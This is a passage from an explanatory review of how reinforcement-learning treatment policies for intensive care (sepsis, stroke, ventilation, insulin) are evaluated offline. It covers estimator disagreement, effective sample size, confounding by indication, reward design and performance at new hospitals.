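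The result is stronger evidence against relying on a policy's own Q-values than for relying on FQE. The simulated clinicians chose treatments at random, so the data contained many examples of every treatment, whereas with hospital records FQE has to extrapolate. Ranking policies is also easier than deciding whether one beats clinicians. An estimator that overrated all 96 policies by the same amount would rank them perfectly but could still make a harmful policy look better than clinicians.

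Luo and colleagues tested the estimators on real sepsis records in their 17,550 evaluations, and the policies' rankings depended heavily on the estimator. The table shows six of the ten policies, scored with the reward based on the early-warning score NEWS2. Scores closer to zero are better, and the clinicians' observed average was −4.39.

| Policy | WIS | Rank by WIS | DR | Rank by DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
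| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | 2 | −0.14 | 1 |
| Random choice | −3.84 | 3 | −0.35 | 4 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | 4 | −0.71 | 8 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | 5 | −0.36 | 5 |
| Always the maximum dose | −4.62 | 9 | −0.19 | 2 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | 10 | −0.51 | 6 |

Always giving the maximum dose of both drugs ranked second under the DR estimator and ninth under WIS. Random choice beat three of the four learned policies under both estimators. Batch-constrained Q-learning (not shown) also scored below random choice. Another naive rule ranked first under WIS, and its choices almost never matched the clinicians'.

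The DR scores are also implausible in themselves. A total of −0.14 would require nearly normal vital signs throughout a stay in intensive care. Even giving every patient no fluid and no vasopressor scored −1.55, far better than the clinicians. The WIS scores are suspicious for a different reason, because three policies, including giving no drugs and a rule that alternates between doses, all scored exactly −4.58. Such ties would be likely if the same few patients carried nearly all the weight each time.

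Luo and colleagues traced part of the problem to their model of clinicians' treatment choices, which made its largest errors on treatments with small probabilities. Adjusting the model so that its confidence matched its accuracy made the largest weights even larger, and some naive rules still scored higher than the clinicians. The outcome model was inaccurate too, and the DR estimator relies on at least one of the two models being accurate. Nobody knows the true values of these policies, so the study cannot show which estimator is best.

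Confidence intervals do not resolve disagreements between estimators. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. It measured outcomes by an accumulated SOFA score, where lower is better. One estimator showed no clear difference, giving 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with heavily overlapping 95% intervals. The paper's own estimator, which allows for treatments missing from the records, gave 62.1 for always and 68.6 for never, with well-separated intervals, suggesting that fluid helps.

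### A large gain from two effective patients

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports two estimators, along with diagnostics that many studies leave out. Its policy chooses among doses that a language model proposes. The researchers tested it on 500 MIMIC-III patients held out from training, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death.

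| Policy | DR | FQE | ESS, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Random choice | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| Network modelled on the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Network imitating clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Language model with value-guided selection | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |

The main result is a doubly robust estimate of a 0.214 gain over clinicians, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Before discounting, that corresponds to about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where 15 per 100 died. Fitted Q evaluation also gives a gain, but of only 0.118. The paper treats agreement between the two methods as more informative than either alone, because importance weights and outcome models fail in different ways.

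The other rows make the gain hard to believe. No policy can have a true value below −1, but random choice scored −1.498, and one patient accounted for 99% of the final weight. The network modelled on the AI Clinician scored higher than clinicians under FQE but far lower under DR.

The imitation network is the most useful check because a policy trained to copy clinicians should have about the same value as theirs. FQE estimated its value as close to the clinicians', but the DR estimate was more than a point below theirs. The network differed only slightly from the model of clinicians' habits used to calculate the weights, but those differences multiplied over about ten steps and left an ESS of 2.5. Since the DR estimator was so far off for a policy whose value is roughly known, it deserves little trust at an ESS of 1.9.

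The interval excludes zero despite the tiny effective sample size because it leaves out some of the uncertainty. The researchers resampled the 500 test patients but kept the fitted models fixed, so the interval does not reflect uncertainty about the models. Resampling also cannot add kinds of patient missing from the test set. One patient had two-thirds of the final weight, and limiting the ratios at each step changed 47% of them. The researchers acknowledge these problems and state that their values are not treatment effects.

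FQE does not depend on the weights, but it has other weaknesses here. It estimated the clinicians' value at 0.567, 0.10 lower than the DR estimate that weighted all 500 patients equally. That difference is almost as large as the gain FQE estimated. The researchers also fitted FQE to the same training patients as the policy's value model, so the same lucky outcomes may have influenced both. The DR estimator uses FQE's predictions, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods.

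The researchers took more care over overlap in a second test, on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital. They blended each policy with the local clinicians' practice until the ESS was at least ten at every time step among the patients used for tuning. The estimated gain fell to 0.058, with an interval of −0.043 to 0.172. The hospital was different and the policy chose only vasopressor doses, so the blending may not explain the whole drop. But the result illustrates a trade-off, because a policy close enough to past care to be evaluated reliably has less room to improve on it.

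### Scoring a policy under other reward weights

A policy may also look good only because researchers scored it with the reward it was trained to maximise. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) proposed checking for this with cross off-policy evaluation, which scores each policy under reward weights it was not trained on.

One team trained reinforcement-learning models to choose ventilator settings for Covid-19 patients, using 1,118 admissions from Dutch intensive-care units. The intermediate reward measured how well the lungs took up oxygen and removed carbon dioxide. The terminal reward combined death, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge. The team trained 69,120 models with six relative weights for the two rewards, from 0.25 to 8, and derived 138,240 policies from them, using a limit on how far settings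 could change at each step. They estimated the policies' value with MAGIC, which blends importance sampling with model predictions.

Of these policies, 17,182 looked good in the first round, but 44% of those did poorly when the team scored them under the other five weights. Their apparent success had depended on a weight whose exact value nobody could justify.

Passing means less than it may seem. Suppose the weight w multiplies the intermediate reward. A policy's gain over clinicians is then

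gain(w) = w × ΔI + ΔT

where ΔI and ΔT are its gains in intermediate and terminal reward. If ΔI is 10 and ΔT is −2, the gain is 0.5 at w = 0.25 and 78 at w = 8. The policy beats clinicians at all six weights, although its patients have worse final outcomes. Scoring the two parts separately would reveal this. The gain is also a straight line in w, so a policy that wins at both 0.25 and 8 must win everywhere in between. With exact estimates, the four middle weights would add nothing to that comparison.

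Roggeveen and colleagues recognise that each part of the reward has to be desirable on its own. Their reward included length of stay in intensive care as a substitute for quality of life, because they lacked data from after discharge. If that term rewards leaving intensive care too early, reweighting the two parts does not remove the flaw.

All six evaluations use the same patients, the same model of how clinicians choose treatments and the same estimator. A patient's importance weight depends on the treatments, not the reward, so a policy with an effective sample size of only two patients has that sample size under every reward. The test therefore shows robustness to the balance between two goals, but not to confounding, rare treatments or a different hospital.

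Picking the highest-scoring policy from many candidates also inflates its estimated value. If all 138,240 policies were as good as clinicians and their estimates had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would still appear more than four standard errors better. The inflation is smaller here because the policies share patients and many are similar, which makes their errors correlated. Still, the highest-scoring policies need to be re-evaluated on data from new patients before anyone relies on their estimated values.

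### What to ask of a reported gain

Zhao recommends that healthcare studies report several estimators, the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. The estimators should rely on different assumptions. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, reports simulations from a learned transition model, FQE, WIS and weighted DR. These four results are not fully independent, because weighted DR combines FQE with importance weights. If the estimates conflict on whether a policy outperforms clinicians, the study has not established a gain, and reporting only the most favourable estimate would hide the conflict.

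Papers should report the effective sample size with every estimate that uses importance weights, along with the largest share of the weight held by any one patient. A figure of "500 test patients" overstates the evidence when two of them determine the result. FQE has no equivalent number, so readers need to know how often clinicians gave the treatments that the policy recommends, and whether the researchers fitted FQE to patients whose data weren't used to train the policy.

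Baselines should include random treatment, no treatment, the maximum dose and a model that imitates clinicians. Running them takes little effort and tests the estimator as much as the policy. If random treatment scores higher than clinicians' care, or the imitation model scores far lower than the care it copies, the same estimator's estimate for a new policy is weak evidence.

A study should report an interval for the difference in value between the policy and clinicians, and state which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. Refitting the models in each resample takes more computing, but it includes model-fitting error that is missed when the models are held fixed. None of these intervals account for confounding. If doctors gave more treatment to patients who looked sicker than their records suggest, every estimator here could be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them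 would not be evidence that they are right.

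## When the reward measures how sick the patient already was

Doctors treat sicker patients more intensively, and sicker patients die more often. Intensive treatment is therefore associated with death in hospital records, even when it helps. This bias, called confounding by indication, affects both the training and the evaluation of a policy, because both rely on the outcomes of past patients.

In an invented example, doctors treat 100 patients and leave another 100 untreated:

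| Group | Severe cases | Severe cases who survived | Mild cases | Mild cases who survived | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 19 (95%) | 67% |
| Untreated | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 76 (95%) | 86% |

Treatment helps severe cases and makes no difference to mild ones. Overall survival is still much lower among treated patients, because most of them were severely ill.

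If the patient's state includes severity, an algorithm can compare equally sick patients. It would estimate survival across all 200 patients at 77.5% if every severe case were treated, compared with 76.5% under the doctors' actual decisions and 72.5% if nobody were treated. If the state omits severity, the algorithm can't distinguish between patients, and it estimates 86% survival if nobody is treated. That policy appears to save 9.5 more lives per 100 patients than the doctors did, but would actually save four fewer.

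Survival is a reasonable goal here, but it depends far more on severity than on treatment. Severity separates the groups by 35 to 45 percentage points, while treatment adds at most 10. A small gap in the severity record can therefore outweigh the whole effect of treatment. Such gaps are likely. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) notes that treatment decisions for the sepsis patients in MIMIC-III probably drew on information that is not in the database.

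### The no-drug policy in sepsis research

One baseline in the original AI Clinician study was a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that this policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions of the model. Ji and colleagues note that other sepsis studies have found the same.

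Jeter and colleagues argued that importance sampling overestimates how well a no-drug policy performs, because the past patients who match that policy are mostly those who were well enough to need no drugs. They argued that it also overestimates the AI Clinician's performance, because when a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians but not against a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

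They also built their own version of the system, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. Its best policy scored about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the clinicians. Yet for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. A policy that exploited this bias would mostly recommend no drugs, but theirs gives more vasopressor than clinicians do. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and a narrower group of patients, which left out the hard decision of whether to start treatment. The clinicians treating the patient with low blood pressure had themselves tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase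 in vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues suggested that some outside factor explained this.

The reply is right that a bias towards less treatment cannot explain the AI Clinician's high score. Jeter and colleagues also do not clearly distinguish training from evaluation. The AI Clinician learned its doses from a transition table, so importance sampling could only influence which of the 500 versions the designers selected.

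But explaining why the estimator fails for one policy does not show that it works for another. With accurate treatment probabilities, importance sampling would not favour healthy patients. In the invented example, each untreated severe case would count four times as much as each untreated mild one, which gives the correct 72.5%. The method fails when the state does not fully capture severity, or when almost no severely ill patients went untreated. Either problem could also distort the estimate for a policy that gives more vasopressor, because the patients who match it may be unusual in ways the state does not capture. The reply's explanation of the patient with low blood pressure implies the same weakness, that the clinicians acted on something missing from the data.

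### An apparent gain in stroke care

Rhee examined how far prognosis can distort an estimated gain, using the records of 44,894 stroke patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals since April 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins. The main outcome was disability after three months on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard terminal reward was

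r = −score/6 − 0.3 (if the patient died) + 0.1 (if the score was 0 or 1)

Another version also subtracted 0.2 if the patient's condition clearly worsened within 72 hours.

Rhee designed 14 rewards and tested five families of algorithms: conservative, batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning, imitation of doctors, and a decision transformer, which predicts treatments from the sequence of earlier events. Under a common reward, none of the five showed an improvement over doctors. The main reward experiments used only conservative Q-learning, so other algorithms might respond differently.

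With the penalty for early worsening, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimated a gain of 0.0101 over doctors (p = 0.0002). The effect is tiny despite the low p-value. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so the gain equals about one patient in 16 improving by one point.

Rhee then subtracted each patient's expected outcome from the reward. A model trained on 743 variables predicted the disability score, and the terminal reward became

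r = −(actual score − predicted score)/6

Suppose one patient has a predicted score of 4 and ends at 3, while another has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 1. Under −score/6, the first patient's reward is −0.50 and the second's is −0.17, so the second patient's treatment looks better. Subtracting the reward for the predicted score changes the first reward to +0.17 and the second to 0. Rhee treated the worsening penalty similarly, subtracting each patient's predicted risk of worsening.

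The table shows the estimated gain for each combination:

| Penalty for early worsening | Original terminal reward | Terminal reward with prognosis subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| Original | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| With prognosis subtracted | Not reported | +0.0025 |

With prognosis subtracted from both parts, the gain was +0.0025 (p = 0.291). Rhee concluded that the earlier gain came from "reward-embedded confounding", meaning the reward contained information about how sick patients had been before treatment.

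The two-by-two experiment was meant to show which part of the reward was responsible. The published average effect of −0.0101 and interaction of −0.0130 match the top two rows of the table, which compare no penalty with the original penalty. In those rows, adjusting the terminal reward lowered the gain by 0.0036 without the penalty and by 0.0167 with it. Rhee describes the experiment as comparing original and adjusted versions of both the terminal reward and the penalty, but the table is missing a combination which that design needs.

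Rhee reports that adjusting the terminal reward accounts for 218.6% of the fall in the estimate from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The percentage exceeds 100 because this adjustment alone made the policy look worse than doctors. Adjusting the penalty as well raised the estimate by 0.0090, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.279).

### Why the E-value gave false reassurance

An E-value estimates how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

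E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Rhee's gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest that only an extremely strong unmeasured factor could explain it. For comparison, a risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 3.4. Rhee argues that the E-value did not reveal the problem because severity was already in the records and entered through the reward. E-values apply only to unmeasured factors, so they cannot show whether a study has adjusted properly for the measured ones.

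The calculation was also unsound. The study had no risk ratio, so Rhee created one by dividing the gain by its standard error and exponentiating the result. The E-value therefore depends on statistical precision as well as effect size, and a trivial gain can have a huge E-value if the estimate is precise enough. For example, treating the 15 cross-validation results as independent would raise the E-value from 18.37 to 302. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard.

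### Does the subtraction prove confounding?

Subtracting prognosis can remove some of the treatment's real benefit. In the invented example, average survival among all severe cases is 58%, which already includes the benefit to the 80 whom doctors treated. Subtracting each severity group's average leaves treated patients 3.2 percentage points ahead of untreated ones. This corrects the direction of the effect but removes 36% of the true average benefit, which is 5 points.

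Rhee checked for this by adding known treatment effects to simulated outcomes, and found that the subtraction removed 24 to 26% of the added effect. A separate calculation gave 27%. Correcting for that loss raises the gain without the penalty from 0.0033 to only 0.0045. But both checks covered only statins and assumed that their effect was the same for everyone.

The loss could also be larger if the prediction model used information from after treatment began. Rhee describes all 743 variables as baseline features. But the paper lists discharge disability, length of stay and discharge destination among the columns removed to prepare the policy's state, which suggests that they may have remained in the prediction model. If so, the subtraction also removed some of the effect of early treatment.

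A more basic objection is that subtracting a prediction based only on baseline information should not change the estimated gain. The subtraction changes each patient's total reward by the same amount whichever policy chooses the treatment, so the policy's gain over the doctors stays the same.

The estimate could have changed anyway for several reasons. FQE may have failed to learn the full effect of severity and attributed some of it to treatment. The prediction model may also have captured severity that the policy's 421 variables missed. Either would support Rhee's explanation. But Rhee also appears to have trained a new policy for each reward, and the adjusted formula drops the death penalty and the bonus for a good outcome. These changes could alter the gain even without confounding. Evaluating one fixed policy under both rewards, with the penalty and bonus kept, would help separate the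 explanations.

The direction of the bias is also puzzling, because confounding by indication usually makes treatment look harmful. Perhaps doctors gave statins less often to sicker patients. They prescribed statins to 92.0% of men under 65 but 87.5% of women aged 75 or over, who had more severe strokes on average. Statins were involved in 57% of the disagreements between the policy and doctors, so a policy that prescribed them more often could have looked better because the patients who received them tended to be healthier.

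The study gives good reason to distrust the original gain, because the gain depended on a change to the reward that should have made little difference. It gives weaker evidence that the gain occurred because the reward included information about prognosis.

Rhee found a similar pattern with disability after one year, where the gain fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004, but those 35,744 patients came from the same registry. The hospitals were specialist centres that mostly followed the same guidelines, which left little room for improvement. Between the two decisions, 98.3% of the patient variables hardly changed, so the study is weak evidence about treatments that doctors adjust every few hours.

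### A checklist for apparent gains

Rhee proposes six checks before treating an estimated gain as evidence of benefit:

1. Confirm the gain with FQE, and do not rely on the policy's own Q-values if they are at least twice as high.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate an E-value for unmeasured confounding.
4. Subtract predicted prognosis from the reward and estimate the gain again.
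5. Compare the result with causal methods that do not use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether the result holds across subgroups.

Rhee's data strongly support the FQE check, since the policies' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high as the FQE estimates. Subtracting prognosis is a useful test of whether a result is stable, provided the rest of the reward stays the same. The E-value check needs a sounder calculation than Rhee's. Rhee derived the checklist from this one registry, so it still needs testing elsewhere.

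### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

End-of-life care creates a different bias. When a patient moves to comfort care, as the man with lung cancer did, doctors may stop vasopressors even though the patient is getting worse. A policy that imitates doctors may learn to reduce treatment as patients deteriorate.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) looked for this kind of copying in two models trained on MIMIC-III. One was a decision transformer that imitated doctors and could see previous doses. The other combined imitation with conservative Q-learning and could not see previous doses.

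The main test varied each patient's lactate across 15 levels, holding everything else constant, and measured how the recommended treatment changed. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment in septic shock, so Ren and Liao expected treatment to increase with lactate.

| Model | Error in predicting doctors' doses | Value estimated by FQE | Rank correlation between lactate and treatment |
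|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with previous doses | 0.0098 | 65.29 | −0.67 |
| Conservative Q-learning, without previous doses | 0.0742 | 63.43 | +1.00 |

The imitation model reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels, then partly reversed that reduction at the highest levels. The other model increased treatment steadily, by about 10% in total. The imitation model failed the test but scored better on standard measures because it closely matched doctors' decisions.

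Ren and Liao attribute the failure to copying care for dying patients, but the data do not record which patients had moved to comfort care. They based their data preparation on that of the AI Clinician, whose code excludes many probable comfort-care patients, according to Ji and colleagues. If Ren and Liao kept that exclusion, their data did not include the most obvious cases.

The test itself may have contributed to the result. Changing lactate without changing previous doses creates combinations that may be rare in real patients, and only the imitation model received those doses as input. The measure also combines fluids and vasopressors, so it does not show which treatment fell. The lactate results come from one training run of each model. They show a worrying response that standard evaluation missed but do not establish its cause.

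A more direct test would be to compare models trained with and without confirmed comfort-care patients. Researchers would need records of decisions about the goals of care, perhaps from clinical notes. These records would also help when a policy trained at one hospital is used at another, because end-of-life practice varies widely. According to a review that Ren and Liao cite, the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%.

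### Checking whether patient groups are comparable

Randomised trials make treated and untreated groups similar, on average, before treatment begins. Researchers using hospital records try to achieve this by weighting patients, and can check the result with a covariate-balance check, which compares the groups' characteristics.

In the invented example, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients are severe cases. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received makes both groups 50% severe. If the weights ignored severity, the original gap would remain, and comparing severity between the weighted groups would reveal it. This check cannot detect differences in something nobody recorded.

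*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this check to sepsis data prepared in the same way as the AI Clinician's. It compared patients who received different sequences of treatment. On test data, weighting generally improved balance for only the first two four-hour steps, and then made it worse. For fluid doses alone, balance improved for four steps. The median stay in the training data was 13 steps.

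Two common methods of stabilising the weights misleadingly appeared to improve balance throughout the stay. The first caps each weight. After enough steps, every patient reaches the cap, so all the weights are equal and have no effect. The second rescales the weights within each group. If only one patient received a particular sequence, that patient has all the group's weight regardless of what the model predicted.

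Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the check is too unreliable over long periods to assess them. A shortage of data seems to be at least part of the problem. With 25 possible treatments, there are 625 possible sequences after two steps and 15,625 after three, nearly as many as the admissions used to train the AI Clinician. With five fluid doses, it takes four steps to reach 625 sequences. Balance therefore stopped improving at the same number of sequences in both cases, although the model also predicted fluid doses more accurately.

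Narrower questions should be easier to check. If the only decision is when to start a second vasopressor, for example, each additional time step adds just one possible sequence of decisions, so many more patients follow each one.

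## When the policy meets new hospitals, new patients or later years

Hospitals use a policy on patients who were not in its training records, always at a later date and often at a different site. Many studies never test how well their models work on such patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 21 machine-learning studies in cardiovascular intensive care. About three-quarters of those studies lacked external validation, which means testing on patients from another institution.

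### What differs between hospitals

Differences in case mix are the mildest source of population shift. If a second hospital admits older patients, but patients in each state respond to treatment as they did at the first, the best treatment for each state stays the same and only the policy's average result changes. A different case mix does harm when the state leaves out something that matters to the choice of treatment, or when states that were rare in training, and so poorly estimated, become common.

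Differences in clinical protocols also affect how well a policy transfers, because the policy controls only part of a patient's care and the rest affects what happens after each dose. A policy also reproduces treatment habits from the hospital where it was trained. *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* (2022) describes a policy for replacing blood salts such as potassium, trained on data from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and then applied to MIMIC-IV, which contains records from a Boston hospital. The policy recommended replacement less often than the Boston clinicians gave it, which the paper attributes to the lower frequency in the Pennsylvania data. The paper treats the policy's similar behaviour in both places as validation, but this similarity does not show whether the Boston patients needed the extra doses.

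Recording habits can put the same patient in a different state. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained an insulin policy called GLUCOSE on MIMIC-IV and tested it on eICU, a database from many American hospitals. The two groups of patients look alike in some respects and very different in others:

| Recorded characteristic | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
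|---|---|---|
| Median age | 68 | 67 |
| At least one glucose reading above 10 mmol/L | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| History of hypertension | 62.0% | 27.3% |
| Previous heart attack | 29.0% | 8.6% |
| Congestive heart failure | 27.1% | 8.0% |
| Valve surgery of unspecified type | 23.2% | 1.7% |

Heart-surgery patients of the same age are unlikely to differ this much in hypertension, so much of the gap probably comes from which diagnoses each database captures. GLUCOSE relies heavily on a score for coexisting illnesses and on the type of surgery, so its inputs could make the same patient look healthier in eICU than in Boston.

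Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers at three hospitals used an American quality measure's definition of sepsis and agreed on when it began in only 36% of cases. Sepsis datasets for reinforcement learning usually set the onset by a fixed rule, which is more consistent, but the resulting time still depends on when staff order tests and enter the results.

Hospitals also differ in which treatments they have and when they use them. A policy cannot help if it recommends a drug that the pharmacy doesn't stock, and it may mislead if local doctors reserve that drug for a different kind of patient.

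Performance can also decline over time at a single hospital. Nguyen and colleagues list changes in documentation, clinical practice, patient mix, monitoring technology and definitions of sepsis as causes. Fluid treatment for septic shock is a current example of changing practice. The American quality measure expects a fixed initial volume of 30 mL per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70 kg adult, while recent guidance favours assessing each patient's response. A policy trained under the older practice has learned the effects of vasopressors given after about two litres of fluid, which may differ from their effects after other volumes.

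### Why predictions travel better than policies

A hospital can check a prediction model by waiting to see what happens, because each patient's outcome shows whether the prediction was right. *Comparing High-Flow Nasal Cannula and Non-Invasive Ventilation in Critical Care* used a model that predicts which patients will need a breathing tube and ventilator. The model performed modestly worse at a second Californian hospital than at the San Diego hospital where researchers developed it. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient who will need them above one who won't, fell from 0.895 to 0.842, and its sensitivity fell from 60% to 55%.

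No patient supplies a right answer for a treatment that the doctor did not give. A policy also changes which states patients reach, so its errors depend on where it takes them. Call the home hospital A and the new one B, and suppose that the starting patients and the rewards are the same at both. The change in a policy's value is then

V_B − V_A = γ Σ D_B(s, a) × Σ [P_B(s′ | s, a) − P_A(s′ | s, a)] × V_A(s′)

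The outer sum runs over all pairs of state and treatment, and the inner sum over next states. D_B(s, a) is the discounted number of times that patients at hospital B would be in state s and receive treatment a *under the new policy*. Differences between the hospitals therefore matter only for the pairs of state and treatment that would occur under that policy.

In an invented example, a model is accurate at the new hospital except for patients on high vasopressor doses, where it overestimates the value of each step by 5 points. Under the local clinicians, patients spend 2% of their time on such doses, so the average error is 0.1 points per step, or 1.4 points over a 14-step stay. Checking the model against those clinicians' records would reveal almost no error. If the policy keeps patients on high doses for 20% of their time, the error over the same stay rises to 14 points.

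Zhao therefore treats the distance between a policy and past practice as a sign of how much of the proposed treatment remains untested.

### From one virtual patient to nine others

Researchers can run a policy on new simulated patients and count the harm directly. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) did this for diabetes in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested eight algorithms that maximise reward while keeping the expected total of a separate safety cost below a limit. The policies recommended meals and mealtime insulin, and the simulated patients did not always follow the recommendations.

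The team trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults with each of three conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one. Each policy learned from one virtual patient in one-day episodes. The team then tested it, without further training, over seven days on nine other virtual patients from the same group. The patients differed in traits the policy could not observe, such as insulin sensitivity.

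Kwon and colleagues cite two safety requirements: glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L for more than 80% of the time, and an average risk index below 5. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both on average, with 83% to 89% of time in range and a risk index of 3.3 to 4.8. On the unseen patients, none of the seven met either requirement. Their time in range fell to 74% to 78%, and their risk index rose to 5.7 to 6.6. The average drop in time in range was about 10 percentage points, or about two and a half more hours a day outside the healthy range. The eighth algorithm performed poorly on both groups, keeping glucose in range less than 40% of the time.

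The risk index for a glucose reading G, in mg/dL, is

r = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The glucose risk index is about 7.7 at both ends of the healthy range. It rises to about 18 for a dangerously low reading of 3.0 mmol/L and about 22 for a high reading of 13.9 mmol/L. Because the index combines the risks of low and high glucose, a rise in its average does not show which became more common. This matters because low glucose can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness within hours, while most harm from moderately high glucose takes much longer.

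Training on one patient is a severe test, and a policy trained on dozens would probably lose less performance on new patients. Some of the nine test patients may also be harder for any policy to treat, even one trained on them. A fairer benchmark would be a policy trained on each test patient, because the gap between the two policies would show how much performance was lost to unfamiliarity. Still, the experiment shows that meeting a safety limit during training is little evidence that a policy will meet it for patients with different physiology. The limit applies to an average over the training patient's episodes and carries no mathematical guarantee for anyone else.

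### A smaller gain in a second database

GLUCOSE is a useful case because its researchers reported the same measures on the development database and an external one. They estimated returns with fitted Q-evaluation. For 10 patients from each database, they also compared hourly insulin doses with those that two senior endocrinologists recommended after seeing the whole course of treatment.

| Measure | MIMIC-IV test patients (920) | eICU patients (649) |
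|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' return | −1.29 | −1.02 |
| GLUCOSE's estimated return | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| Clinicians' average difference from endocrinologists' doses | 1.97 units | 2.24 units |
| GLUCOSE's average difference from endocrinologists' doses | 0.90 units | 1.90 units |

GLUCOSE's estimated gain over clinicians fell from 1.29 to 0.39, and its advantage in dosing fell from 1.07 units to 0.34, both drops of about 70%. Most of the fall in estimated gain came from GLUCOSE scoring lower, and the rest came from the eICU clinicians scoring better than those in Boston.

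Population shift may not explain all of this. The team trained 200 models and chose the one with the best lower confidence bound on the MIMIC-IV test patients, so the MIMIC-IV estimate was probably too high. The dosing comparison is less affected because the team did not use it to choose the model, but it covers only 20 patients.

The external result still favours GLUCOSE, and it is the better guide to what another hospital might expect. But it is a retrospective estimate from fitted Q-evaluation, which is less reliable where a policy departs from past care. GLUCOSE recommended the same dose as clinicians only 20% of the time in eICU, down from 27% in MIMIC-IV.

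### When following the policy goes with better outcomes

Two larger external tests asked whether patients did better when their doctors happened to do what the policy would have recommended.

OVISS, a study by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, examined when to add vasopressin for patients already on noradrenaline. *OVISS*, a review of the study on the critical-care website The Bottom Line, reports that the team trained the model on 3,608 patients from Californian hospitals and validated it on 10,845, with three external datasets. Across the validation groups, between 9% and 75% of patients were on ventilators, and clinicians had started vasopressin in 20% to 48%.

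The model recommended starting vasopressin earlier than clinicians did, at a noradrenaline dose of 0.20 rather than 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Among patients who received vasopressin, those who started it when the model would have had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Because this association appears across such different hospitals, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one hospital's records.

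The association between off-model timing and death could still come from differences between patients. The study's E-value was 1.46, so an unmeasured factor that raised both the chance of off-model timing and the risk of death by 46% could account for the whole association. For the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, the E-value is about 1.27. The Bottom Line's review notes that the model had no data on heart ultrasound, skin perfusion or response to fluid, all of which doctors may consider before starting vasopressin. It also notes that when the parts of the reward other than death were given equal weight, the model did not find a policy that scored better than clinicians.

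OVISS also did not test the model on later years. The Californian records run from 2012 to 2023, and the external datasets end in 2015, 2019 and 2020.

VentPilot recommends ventilator settings. Its team developed it on 3,002 adults, then tested it on 283 at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, according to *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), an essay in Nonalgorithmic, a publication by the researcher Azra Bihorac. Ventilator-free days are days alive and breathing without a machine, usually counted over four weeks. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more of these days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo, after weighting to make the groups comparable.

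The figure may be smaller at Mayo because the policy works less well there, or the Seoul figure may be high by chance, since it comes from far fewer patients. The more serious problem, which also weakened the AI Clinician's finding on matching doses, is that agreement with an algorithm may be more common in patients whose illness was easier to manage, as Nonalgorithmic notes. Results from a second hospital can reproduce that bias as easily as a real benefit.

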